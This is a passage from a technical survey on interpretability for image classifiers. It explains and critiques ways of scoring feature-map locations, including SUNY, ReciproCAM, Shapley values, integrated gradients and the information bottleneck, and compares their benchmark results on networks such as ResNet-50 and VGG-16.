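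Matched replacement partly answers the objection, because every vector in the altered map comes from a real run of the network, but the combination may still be one that no photograph would produce. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, receptive fields cover most of the image, so removing a cue from the photograph changes many of the 196 feature vectors. If only one vector is replaced, the other 195 still contain traces of the cue. Replacing all of them would give exactly the feature map of the cue-free image, but the score would no longer describe a single location. Replacing larger groups of locations therefore makes the altered map more realistic but the score less local.

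The vector at a location may also carry information from elsewhere in the image. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested a transformer trained to count objects on images with one object and with two. Copying a middle-layer vector at object A from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Object A was present in both images, so the change came from information about the total count, which the vector at A had picked up from the rest of the image. The replacement showed that the model used this vector, but it did not show that the appearance of object A was responsible for the new answer.

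### Removing a location and keeping only that location

So far the interventions have removed one location and kept the others. The reverse is to keep one location and replace all the others. Removal tests whether a location is necessary for the output, and keeping it alone tests whether it is sufficient. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, turned both into scores. For a set of features A and a class c, they are

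necessity = (p_c(all) − p_c(without A)) / p_c(all)

sufficiency = p_c(only A) / p_c(all)

where p_c is the probability of class c under each condition. SUNY applies them to whole channels or filters, but the same definitions work if A is a set of locations. If c is the true class, a negative necessity score means that the network does better without A.

The table below applies the two formulas to a, with a = b = 1, a baseline of zero and three possible versions of the later layers. It uses the output in place of the probability.

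| Later layers | Output with both | Without a | Only a | Necessity of a | Sufficiency of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the output needs both locations. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the separate drops add up to 2 even though the output was only 1 to begin with. In the second row, either location is enough, so removing only one doesn't change the output. A map made by removing locations one at a time would show no importance anywhere, even though removing both brings the output to zero. This is a realistic problem for images, because several neighbouring locations often hold similar evidence. Izadi and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that delete parts of the image.

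The last row is additive, like average pooling with a linear head and no bias, and its two scores agree. A gap between necessity and sufficiency therefore indicates that locations interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by patching one component includes its interactions with others. In the first row, for instance, a adds 1 to the output when b is present and 0 when b is absent, so its whole measured effect comes from the combination. Shapley values deal with this by averaging a location's effect over all the orders in which locations could be added.

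SUNY also uses Shapley values, and produces one heatmap for necessity and one for sufficiency. In a photograph that VGG-16 correctly classified as "dog sled", the sled was necessary and the dog sufficient. The maps were more informative for images of kingfishers. The sufficiency maps were similar across these images, centred on the head and the belted neck, which is consistent with the network always identifying the family correctly. The necessity maps highlighted the belly, which separates the species. In one image of a belted kingfisher that the network mistook for a ringed kingfisher, the necessity map highlighted a red belly like a ringed kingfisher's.

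These are chosen examples, and the measured advantage over older methods is small. Xuan and colleagues tracked the class probability as they deleted pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and again as they added pixels in the same order. A good map should give a low average probability in the first test and a high one in the second. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the gap between the two averages was 0.546 for SUNY's better version and 0.531 for Score-CAM, the best of the older methods.

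### ReciproCAM keeps one location at a time

Byun and Lee (2022), in *Recipro-CAM*, built a location map entirely from the second kind of intervention. Their method, ReciproCAM, splits the network at a chosen layer into a first part f, which computes the feature map, and a second part g, which computes the logits. For a map with N = H × W locations, it creates N masks. Mask M^n is 1 at location n and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying the feature map by it leaves just one feature vector. The score for class c is the probability the network then gives that class:

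y_c^n = softmax(g(f(I) ⊙ M^n))_c

where I is the image and ⊙ is multiplication cell by cell. A final step stretches the N scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

S_c = (y_c − min y_c) / (max y_c − min y_c)

Recipro-CAM needs no gradients, so it also works on deployed models that can run but can't be trained. In a revised version of *Recipro-CAM*, Byun and Lee (2023) timed it on ResNet-50 at 13.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 16.0 for Grad-CAM and 2,039.7 for Score-CAM. Score-CAM makes a masked copy of the photograph for each of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last feature map, so it runs the whole network thousands of times. Recipro-CAM runs only the layers after the mask, and does so 49 times.

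Byun and Lee's main measure of quality is ADCC, which combines three properties of a map on a scale up to 100. It rewards maps that highlight a small area, that keep the network confident when it sees only that area, and that stay similar when recomputed from it. ReciproCAM scored 80.8 on ResNet-50 and Score-CAM 78.1. It also led on four of the other five networks, by 1.8 to 5.1 points, and lost on VGG-16 by 1.4. (Byun and Lee (2024), in *ReciproCAM*, the workshop version, give the gains as 1.78 to 3.72%, which leaves out the largest one in the 2022 paper's results.)

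ReciproCAM's lead comes from highlighting smaller areas. When ResNet-50 was given only the highlighted areas, its confidence fell by an average of 15.7% with ReciproCAM and 8.6% with Score-CAM, so Score-CAM's maps retained more of the evidence. Byun and Lee took the figures for rival methods from earlier work instead of running those methods again. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, lists ReciproCAM as the state of the art but gives its limitation as "Not reproducible", although Byun and Lee link to their code.

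There is a less obvious problem with the scale of the scores. Suppose the mask is applied just before ResNet-50's average pooling. The pooling still divides by 49, although 48 of the vectors are now zero, so the logits are

z = (1/49) W h_n + b

where h_n is the vector that was kept. This is the location's local logits again, shrunk 49-fold apart from the bias. Take a location whose local logit for "cat" is ten points above all 999 other classes, and ignore the bias. Kept alone, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.12%, compared with 0.10% for a completely empty map. By SUNY's formula, even this location is nowhere near sufficient. The final stretching hides this by turning the highest score into 1, however small it was. ReciproCAM's values can therefore rank the locations within one image, but they can't be compared between images, and a score of 0 doesn't show whether a location opposes the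 class or is merely the least helpful. Dividing by the number of locations kept, instead of by 49, would give the local logits exactly.

Each masked run produces scores for every class, so an analyst who knows the correct label could compute a margin at each location with no extra runs. Byun and Lee instead map one class at a time, usually the predicted one. For one photograph of a spoonbill, ResNet-50 predicted "pelican" with a probability of 23%, and the "pelican" map was brightest around the beak. This suggests that the mistake came from the beak, though the map alone can't show that the beak counts against "spoonbill".

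Byun and Lee also tried a wider mask, which keeps a 3 × 3 block of locations and weights them by a Gaussian, so the centre counts most. *ViT-ReciproCAM* (Byun and Lee, 2023) then applied both masks to DeiT, a family of vision transformers, where each patch of the image has its own vector, called a token. The table gives ADCC scores, with the best competing method from each paper in the last column.

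| Network | One location kept | 3 × 3 Gaussian | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| DeiT-Base | 59.0 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| DeiT-Small | 58.6 | 70.3 | 64.5 |

Byun and Lee take the small difference in the ResNets as evidence that a single feature vector represents its region well. If the mask is applied right before the pooling, there is a simpler explanation. With a linear head, the wider mask produces a weighted sum of the contributions from nine locations, which mostly just blurs the original map. In the transformers, the masked tokens still pass through the last block, and a single token did worse there than the competing method.

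The transformer version doesn't strictly keep one location either, because it also keeps the class token, an extra vector that belongs to no location, collects information from the whole image and feeds the final prediction. The one-location scores depended heavily on this token. Removing it raised the score by 8.0 points in DeiT-Base and lowered it by 10.6 points in DeiT-Small. With the 3 × 3 mask, removing it changed the score by less than a point in both models.

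### Changing part of a feature vector

An analyst can also remove one component of a location's vector and leave the rest unchanged. Sharma did this in a ConvNeXt-Tiny network that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature map has 7 × 7 locations and 768 channels. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder on the feature vectors. This small network rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries, called sparse features, from a learned dictionary of 8,192. Some sparse features matched recognisable things, such as landing gear or fuselage windows, though none perfectly.

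Sharma chose eight sparse features by hand and took the 50 patches that activated each one most. In one experiment, Sharma blurred the patch in the photograph. In the other, Sharma set the sparse feature to zero in the feature map, either at its strongest location or at all 49 locations, and ran the rest of the network. The figures are averages over the eight features, and those for the second experiment exclude the error that the autoencoder introduces.

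| Change | Drop in true-class logit | Drop in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Random patch blurred | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| 3 × 3 block around the chosen patch blurred | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 × 3 block blurred | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Sparse feature removed at its strongest location | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Sparse feature removed at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |

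Removing a feature where it was strongest barely affected the output. Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and locations. That is probably right, but the contrast with blurring exaggerates how widely it is spread. Blurring a patch damages everything in it and alters the feature vectors of all the locations whose receptive fields include it, whereas removing a feature changes only one of the 8,192 features in one vector. The network then averages that vector with 48 others, so a drop of 0.007 in the image's logit corresponds to a drop of about 0.34 in the local logit, which is larger but still small.

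The rows for random patches are better evidence that the contributions of different locations overlap. A 3 × 3 block covers at most nine times the area of one patch, yet blurring it had about 13 times the effect. One would expect this if neighbouring patches can partly substitute for each other until all of them are blurred.

### A comparison with transformers

Izadi and colleagues keep one region at a time, as ReciproCAM does, but fill the rest of the grid with vectors the network produces for a blank white image, instead of zeros. They run a vision transformer on the photograph and on the blank image. They then insert the photograph's internal vectors for one image patch and its eight neighbours into the run on the blank image, at every layer from the first to about two-thirds of the way through the network. They record the score of the chosen class to test whether the region is sufficient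 for that class.

The method generally beat older ones. In ViT-L/16, its highest-scoring point fell on the labelled object in 73% of images, against 53% for the next best method, each with an uncertainty of about four points. In DINOv2-L, its figure was only 41%, slightly below Grad-CAM's 44%. Inserting a single patch without its neighbours gave the worst results of the versions compared, consistent with Byun and Lee's findings for DeiT. Continuing the insertion into the last third of the layers also made the maps less reliable, which Izadi and colleagues attribute to late layers mixing in background information.

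They acknowledge that the combined run still doesn't follow the normal distribution of activations, but they found no harm from this and think vision transformers tolerate it well. They also say the method mainly suits transformers, despite some favourable tests on convolutional networks. One reason for caution with convolutional networks is that the next 3 × 3 filter blends the inserted vectors with the neighbouring cells, whereas a transformer's class token can attend to them directly. The choice of baseline is therefore likely to matter more in convolutional networks, especially when the analyst keeps only one location.

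## How is credit divided when locations act together?

A network may need to see only one of a cat's ears, either one, to recognize the cat, or it may need to see both. Removing one location at a time gives misleading scores in both cases, as the earlier two-location examples showed. The scores are all zero when either location is enough, and they add up to twice the output when the network needs both. We can call the two locations A and B, set the output to 1 when the network has what it needs and 0 otherwise, and add a third location, C, that has no effect in either case.

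### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payment among players who have earned it together. Start with no players, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each player with the increase that follows. A player's Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. Here the players are locations and the payment is the network's output. Three locations have six orders:

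| Order | A, if either is enough | B, if either is enough | A, if both are needed | B, if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

C adds nothing in any order, so its value is 0. In both cases the three values now add up to 1.

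For the general formula, let v(S) be the output when the locations in the set S keep their feature vectors and all the others hold the baseline. With n locations, the Shapley value of location i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the locations in S come before i.

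Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Shap-CAM*, applied this formula to the locations of a network's last convolutional layer. They chose it because Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full map and the output for the baseline map.
- Symmetry: two locations that always add the same amount get the same score.
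- Null player: a location that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if the output is a weighted sum of two other outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The axioms determine how to divide the output only after the analyst has chosen the function v, which means choosing a baseline and an output to track. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about all Shapley methods, which have the same aim but divide up different functions.

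With average pooling and a linear head, there is no need to go through the orders at all. Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, derived an exact formula for networks that compare two images. The same reasoning gives, for a classifier's logit of class c,

φ_i = (1/n) w_c · (h_i − r)

where h_i is the location's feature vector, r is the baseline vector and w_c holds the head's weights for the class. With a baseline of zero, this is the location's ordinary share of the logit, without the bias. In the earlier example with four locations, the 1.5 points that location A contributed to the margin of cat over dog were therefore already its Shapley value.

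### Estimating the values

The formula has no such shortcut at earlier layers. A 14 × 14 map has 2^196 subsets of locations, or about 10^59, so Zheng and colleagues estimate the values from randomly drawn orders. They start with a map that holds only the baseline, restore the real feature vectors one at a time, and run the later layers after each step. All orders share the same first and last maps, so m orders take 195m + 2 passes through the later layers, or 19,502 passes for a hundred orders. Zheng and colleagues used 10,000 orders, which for a map of this size means almost two million passes per image, compared with 196 for removing locations one at a time.

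Their results hardly justify the extra computation. They used each heatmap to mask the photograph and measured how far the class probability fell. On 2,000 ImageNet images, VGG-16's probability fell by an average of 28.0% with their maps, 31.5% with Score-CAM's and 47.8% with Grad-CAM's. The share of the heatmap inside the labelled box was almost the same for all the methods, at 40.5% for theirs and 40.2% for the next best.

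Estimating Shapley values from randomly sampled orders also leaves an error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*). Suppose any one of 196 locations is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Each location then has a Shapley value of 1/196, or about 0.005, because it gets all the credit in the 1 in 196 orders where it comes first. With 100 sampled orders, the typical error is 0.007, which is larger than the value itself. With 10,000, it falls to 0.0007. The example also shows that a location can have a tiny Shapley value and still be enough for the prediction, because it shares the credit with so many others.

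Drawing each order together with its reverse improves the estimate. A comes before B in one order and after it in the other, so a single pair gives exactly one half in both examples above. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of paired sampling, each pair takes twice as many evaluations as there are players, or 392 for this map.

Other estimators use regression. KernelSHAP, the most popular, evaluates random subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. Witter and colleagues fit a model made of decision trees, whose Shapley values they can calculate quickly, and use sampling only to correct the trees' errors. In tests on eight datasets, their method had up to 11 times less error than sampled orders and up to 6.5 times less than KernelSHAP. It does worse than KernelSHAP when few subsets are evaluated, because there is too little data to fit the trees well.

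### What the average hides

Even exact Shapley values are the same for the two cases in the table, so an analyst can't tell from a value of one half whether the network needs A.

A Shapley value of zero is ambiguous too, because a location can have no effect or have effects that cancel. Zheng and colleagues describe two locations, A and B, that raise the network's confidence if both are present or both absent, and lower it if only one is present. They offer this as a case that Shapley values handle well, because the formula takes every combination into account. But if the output is 1 with both or neither and 0 with only one, A contributes −1 when it joins before B and +1 when it joins after. These average to a Shapley value of 0, the same as for a location that never affects the output.

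*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) examines redundancy in data rather than in feature maps. In its example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, the other two add no information about the outcome, yet the Shapley values are 2/6 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. Zheng and Raskutti propose taking the smallest contribution instead, which gives 0, 0 and 1.

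Using the minimum as a score works only if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. This condition fails when the output depends on A and B together. A adds nothing alone but adds 1 once B is present, so its minimum is 0 even though the output depends on it. Zheng and Raskutti prove the condition for prediction problems under standard assumptions, but they have to assume it for the internal parts of a network. The minimum is a risky score for locations because networks often respond to combinations of features.

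A better way to separate the two cases is to measure the interaction directly. Hamilton and colleagues use Harsanyi dividends, which give each group of players whatever it earns beyond the dividends of its smaller groups. If the baseline output is zero, the dividend of A and B together is

d(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B)

The pair's dividend is +1 when the network needs both locations and −1 when either is enough. Splitting every dividend equally among the members of its group gives the Shapley values. Location A gets half of +1 if the network needs both, and its own dividend of 1 plus half of −1 if either is enough. Both shares equal one half, so splitting the dividends removes the difference between the two cases.

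The drawback of scoring pairs is their number, since 196 locations form 19,110 pairs. Hamilton and colleagues also developed an estimator for pairwise interactions that needed about a tenth as many evaluations as earlier sampling methods in tests on small random networks. Those networks had 15 inputs, far fewer than the locations in a typical feature map.

### Integrated gradients in a hidden layer

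Computing gradients takes much less computation than sampling. One backward pass through the later layers gives the effect of a tiny change in each value of the feature map. Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding value and summing over channels gives a score for each location. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that these scores are the Shapley values of a simplified network in which a linear approximation around the actual feature map replaces the later layers.

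That approximation fails in the same two cases as removal. Let a and b be 1 when their locations are intact and 0 at the baseline. Then ab describes a network that needs both locations, and a + b − ab describes one for which either is enough. With both locations intact, the gradient with respect to a is 1 for ab and 0 for a + b − ab, the same scores that removal gave.

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over a path from the baseline map F′ to the actual map F. Let s be the output the analyst wants to explain. The contribution of channel k at location i is

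IG_ik = (F_ik − F′_ik) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(F′ + α(F − F′)) / ∂F_ik dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the whole map changes gradually from baseline to original. A location's score is the sum over its channels. Along the path, the gradient with respect to a is α for the product ab and 1 − α for a + b − ab, and both average one half.

The contributions add up because of the chain rule. At each point on the path, the rate at which s changes is the sum, over all the values in the map, of each value's gradient times its own rate of change, which is F_ik − F′_ik. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives the total change, so

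Σ_i Σ_k IG_ik = s(F) − s(F′)

This property is called completeness and is the same as the efficiency axiom. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a few steps, so the total credit only approximately equals the change in output. With ten steps, at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each location in the product example gets 0.55 instead of 0.5. Comparing the total credit with the real change in output is therefore an easy way to check whether there are enough steps.

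Integrated gradients don't always agree with Shapley values. Suppose the output is min(1, 2a + b), where a and b are the values at two locations and both rise from 0 to 1. Either location alone is enough to bring the output to 1, so each has a Shapley value of one half. Integrated gradients follow a path on which both values rise together. The output stops rising a third of the way along, and until then a raises it twice as fast as b. Integrated gradients therefore assign two thirds of the credit to a and one third to b, which reflects the strength of each signal in a way the Shapley values don't. The credits add up to 1 under both methods.

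Hamilton and colleagues compared integrated gradients with estimated Shapley values on image search, where the output is the similarity of two photographs. They blurred the 30% of pixels with the highest scores and measured how far the similarity changed. With a ResNet-50, integrated gradients over the feature map's locations scored 0.11, the same as estimated Shapley values, while Grad-CAM scored 0.08. The integrated gradients also added up to nearly the right total, with an error of 0.03, compared with 14.9 for Grad-CAM. For this task at least, integrated gradients seem to be a good substitute for Shapley values and need only a small fraction of the computation.

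Cai instead keeps the gradient at the actual map and adds a correction for how the gradient changes nearby. This gives exactly one half in both of the examples above and needs only one extra backward pass. On ResNet-50, it improved the ADCC score for heatmap quality only slightly, from 78.6 with Grad-CAM to 78.8. The gain may be small because Cai applied both methods just before the average pooling, where the logits are already a simple sum and there is little interaction to correct.

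There is also a choice of path. The formula above mixes two feature maps, and the mixtures may not correspond to any image. In *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), the path runs through images instead, from a baseline image to the photograph, and the score of a hidden value is the total gradient flowing through it. The name for this score is conductance. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that it equals integrated gradients along the curved path the feature map follows as the image changes:

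∫₀¹ (∂s/∂F_ik) · (dF_ik/dα) dα

Conductance is also complete. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the calculation to groups of hidden values, and a location is one such group, with one value from each channel. The network produces every feature map on this path from an actual input, although a half-faded photograph is an unusual input too.

The largest application to a convolutional network is *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, published in March 2026. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues calculated contributions to the highest logit in ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using ten integration steps. This took 4.1 hours for 16 layers, or about 0.3 seconds per image. The contributions were sparser across the image than the activations, and their signs showed whether an activation raised or lowered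 the logit. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, but even a strong one can lower the logit. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. This tendency weakened with depth, so later channels acted more consistently for or against the output.

The study then scores each channel by summing its contributions over all locations, and looks for groups of channels that work together. For "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in two such groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. This is good evidence that the contributions identify channels the network uses. The experiment doesn't test the individual location scores, because they were summed into the channel scores.

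### Measuring information in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, don't divide up the output at all. They look for the least information the network needs to make its prediction. Their method, the information bottleneck, replaces part of the feature map R with random noise:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε has the same mean and variance as the normal activations at that point. Each channel at each location has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the value passes through unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise is left. An optimiser adjusts all the λ values for one image to minimise

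L = L_CE + β L_I

where L_CE is the classification loss for the target class, L_I is the amount of information that gets through and β sets the balance between them. Schulz and colleagues start with almost no noise, take ten optimisation steps and average over ten noisy copies at each step, so one heatmap takes 100 runs. They also blur the λ values slightly, because the optimiser otherwise produces a grid pattern.

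To measure the information, they compare the distribution of the noisy value with that of pure noise. If the original value lies z standard deviations from its mean, the information in bits is

[ −ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²z² − 1) / 2 ] / ln 2

A value two standard deviations from the mean carries 1.18 bits when half of it is replaced by noise, and none when all of it is. A location's score is the sum of these bits over its channels. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces had up to 3 bits per pixel after the map was enlarged, and a tree had almost none.

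The total is an upper limit on the true information, partly because the calculation treats the values as independent. A score of zero therefore guarantees that the network doesn't need that location for its prediction, provided the network still makes that prediction once the noise is added. When Schulz and colleagues set β too high, the optimiser discarded everything and the probability of the correct class fell to zero, so a blank map in that case doesn't show that the locations are unneeded.

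The bottleneck can separate the two cases that Shapley values do not distinguish. If the network needs both A and B, both have to keep some information. If either is enough, the solution that keeps the least information may be to retain one and replace the other with noise. Which one is retained may depend on chance, and the other is then indistinguishable from C. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard some of the evidence when a photograph shows several objects of the same class.

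The evaluation compared the bottleneck with ten other methods using three kinds of test. The first measures how many of the highest-scoring pixels fall inside the box around the object, for boxes that cover less than a third of the image. The second replaces square tiles of the image with a constant colour, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measures the gap between the two resulting curves. The third masks random parts of the image and measures how closely the drop in the class's logit follows the total score of the masked parts. In this third test, the bottleneck did best on both networks once the mask covered more than 2% of the pixels. The table gives the results of the box and tile tests, for tiles of 14 × 14 pixels and β = 10/k, where k is the number of values in the feature map. Higher is better in every column.

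| Method | In the box, ResNet-50 | In the box, VGG-16 | Tile test, ResNet-50 | Tile test, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.541 | 0.517 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.372 | 0.396 | 0.424 | 0.453 |
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The bottleneck's lead is large in the box test and very small or absent in the tile test. Schulz and colleagues also tuned their method's settings on the tile test but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors suggested. The box test is fairer in this respect, but a method scores well on it by finding the object, and the network may rely on something else.

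Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) that the method gets worse in earlier layers. It assumes that the noisy values follow a normal distribution. This is reasonable deep in the network, but near the input it makes the estimate of information too high, so the optimiser adds too much noise. As they moved the bottleneck from the middle of VGG-16 to its first layer, the broom in one photograph gradually disappeared from the map. They also object to enlarging a coarse map to the size of the photograph, but this only matters for pixel scores, because location scores need no enlarging.

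Zhang and colleagues also criticise methods based on Shapley values. In their tests, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepSHAP did poorly at finding the pixels that mattered, so the axioms behind these methods clearly don't guarantee useful scores. However, the tests applied the methods to pixels, and Hamilton and colleagues explain that gradients carry little information there because a well-trained network ignores small changes. The same methods may well do better on deep feature maps, as integrated gradients did in the image search test.

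### Scores with a sign

Shapley values and integrated gradients can show that a location counts against a class, because they can be negative, whereas the bottleneck's scores are in bits and can't be. The bottleneck tends to remove harmful evidence along with irrelevant evidence. Schulz and colleagues report that the network usually gives the target class a probability close to 1 after the optimisation, and infer that the noise removed only evidence against that class. If a lake behind a land bird pushes the network toward the wrong class, the lake would probably get close to zero bits, as a bare wall would.

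A positive score shows that a location is reliable only when the output being explained is for the correct class. Melander and colleagues explain the highest logit, and Cai explains the predicted class, so on a misclassified image a positive score means support for the wrong class. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the hammerhead map was brightest on the tail, so the tail's locations were important but supported the wrong class.

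The logit of the correct class still leaves out rival classes, but the analyst can instead score locations on the gap between two logits. Because Shapley values are linear, the score for the gap is the difference between the scores for the two logits. This needs no extra passes through the later layers, since every pass produces all the logits. With integrated gradients, the analyst can use the gap itself as the output. Melander and colleagues tried this with the two highest logits and found the contributions about as sparse as before.

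The probability of the correct class takes all its rivals into account. Let E_c be the gradient-based map for the logit of class c, and p_c the class's probability. Cai proves that the map for the probability is

p_c Σ_{j≠c} p_j (E_c − E_j)

Each location's score therefore sums how much more the location contributes to the scored class than to each other class, with more weight on the more probable classes. These scores shrink to almost nothing when the scored class's probability is close to 1. ResNet-18 gave one photograph of an axolotl a probability within 10^−15 of 1, and the map for the probability did not show the animal. To avoid this, Cai computes the map for the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. Like Grad-CAM, Cai's method then sets negative scores to zero, so an analyst looking for locations that count against a class has to read the scores before that step.

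## How can one fitted model give every location both scores?

Li and colleagues get both scores at any convolutional layer by fitting a simpler model to the network's outputs on a set of images. The model turns each location's feature vector into an arrow in three-dimensional space. The arrow's length represents the location's importance, and its direction represents the class the location favours. Importance can also be measured by replacing a location's feature vector, but this takes extra runs of the later layers. Local logits also show which class a location favours, but the network's own head can produce them only at the last feature map.

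The table lists the three stages of the fit, in the order in which the code that Li and colleagues released runs them.

| Stage | What the analyst fits | What the fit has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Class directions | One arrow for each image and one for each class | The network's class probabilities |
| Importance weights | A weight for each location and each channel | How similar the network's outputs are for different images |
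| Location arrows | One arrow for each location | The same similarities, with arrows that line up with the class directions |

In the formulas below, h_i is the feature vector at location i and u_i is its arrow. (Li and colleagues write f^(r) and h^(r) for these.)

### Class directions

The method begins with whole images. Let f be the list of numbers that enters the network's last fully connected layer for image x. A matrix M with three rows projects it to

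g = M f

which has only three numbers and can therefore be drawn as an arrow. Each class c also has an arrow, μ_c, with a length of 1. The cosine of the angle between g and μ_c measures how well the image fits the class. It is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

To turn cosines into probabilities, the model uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve for directions. The density at direction o is

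p(o | μ, κ) = C(κ) exp[κ cos(μ, o)]

where μ is the direction of the peak and C(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The concentration, κ, sets how narrow the peak is. At κ = 0 all directions are equally likely, and at a very large κ nearly all the probability lies close to μ.

Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, used a mixture of these distributions, one for each cluster, to group text documents by their word counts. They scaled every document's vector to length 1, because the length of a document has little to do with its topic. Li and colleagues keep the length and use it to set the concentration. They treat a feature as a clean part plus random noise:

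f = f* + ε

The same amount of noise rotates a short arrow more than a long one, so a short arrow's direction is less certain. The concentration κ(l) therefore increases with the arrow's length l.

Li and colleagues find κ(l) by simulation. They draw 10,000 clean vectors, add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every component, scale the results to length 1 and average them. The length of this average, r̄, is close to 1 if the noisy vectors still agree and close to 0 if they point everywhere. The concentration in d dimensions is then

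κ = r̄ (d − r̄²) / (1 − r̄²)

This is an approximation that Banerjee and colleagues derived because the exact equation has no closed-form solution. It is accurate enough here, giving 10.16 for a true concentration of 10 in ten dimensions. If the clean arrows are three-dimensional and all point in exactly the same direction, arrows of length 0.5 have a concentration of about 0.8, arrows of length 1 about 1.7, and arrows of length 3 about 9.4.

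The model's probability that image x belongs to class c is

Q(c | x) = π_c exp[κ(l) cos(g, μ_c)] / Σ_j π_j exp[κ(l) cos(g, μ_j)]

where l is the length of g, π_c is the overall share of class c and the sum runs over all classes. The constant C(κ) cancels because the concentration depends on the arrow's length and is the same for every class.

Fitting alternates between the class arrows and the matrix M. With M fixed, the analyst calculates each image's class probabilities from the current arrows. Each μ_c then moves to the weighted average direction of the image arrows, where an image counts for more if it probably belongs to class c and if its arrow is long. Each π_c becomes the average probability of its class. With the class arrows fixed, gradient descent adjusts M to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's probabilities P and the model's probabilities Q:

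KL = Σ_c P(c | x) log[P(c | x) / Q(c | x)]

averaged over the images. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree. If the network gives an image 80% for cat and 20% for dog while the arrow gives 50% for each, it is 0.19. An image that the network classifies confidently needs a long arrow near one class direction, and an uncertain image needs a short arrow or one that lies between classes. The true labels play no part in this.

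Law, Snell and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a way to project images so that they keep a classifier's probabilities, in *Dimensionality Reduction for Representing the Knowledge of Probabilistic Models*, and Li and colleagues use that method for comparison. Unlike the text-clustering model, the image model gives every class the same spread, whether its photographs are very varied or nearly identical. Banerjee and colleagues found that giving each cluster its own concentration improved the text-clustering results, especially on difficult data.

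### Importance weights

The next stage compares images in pairs. Let z₁ and z₂ be the network's class outputs for images x₁ and x₂. Li and colleagues express the similarity of the outputs as a probability:

P(x₂ | x₁) = exp[κ_p cos(z₂, z₁)] / Z

Z sums the numerator over every image that could replace x₂, and κ_p is a fixed concentration. Two cat photographs with nearly the same class outputs get a high value, while a photograph of a cat and one of a bus get a low value.

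The model has to reproduce these probabilities from the feature maps. It treats an image much as a simple text search treats a document, as a collection of parts whose order doesn't matter. For each location i in x₂, the method finds the best match among all the locations j in x₁. The match score is

m_i = max_j Σ_k v_k ĥ_2ik ĥ_1jk

where k runs over the channels, v_k is the weight of channel k, and the hats mean that each feature vector has first been divided by its own length. With equal channel weights, this is the cosine between the two vectors divided by the number of channels. The fitted similarity of the images is then

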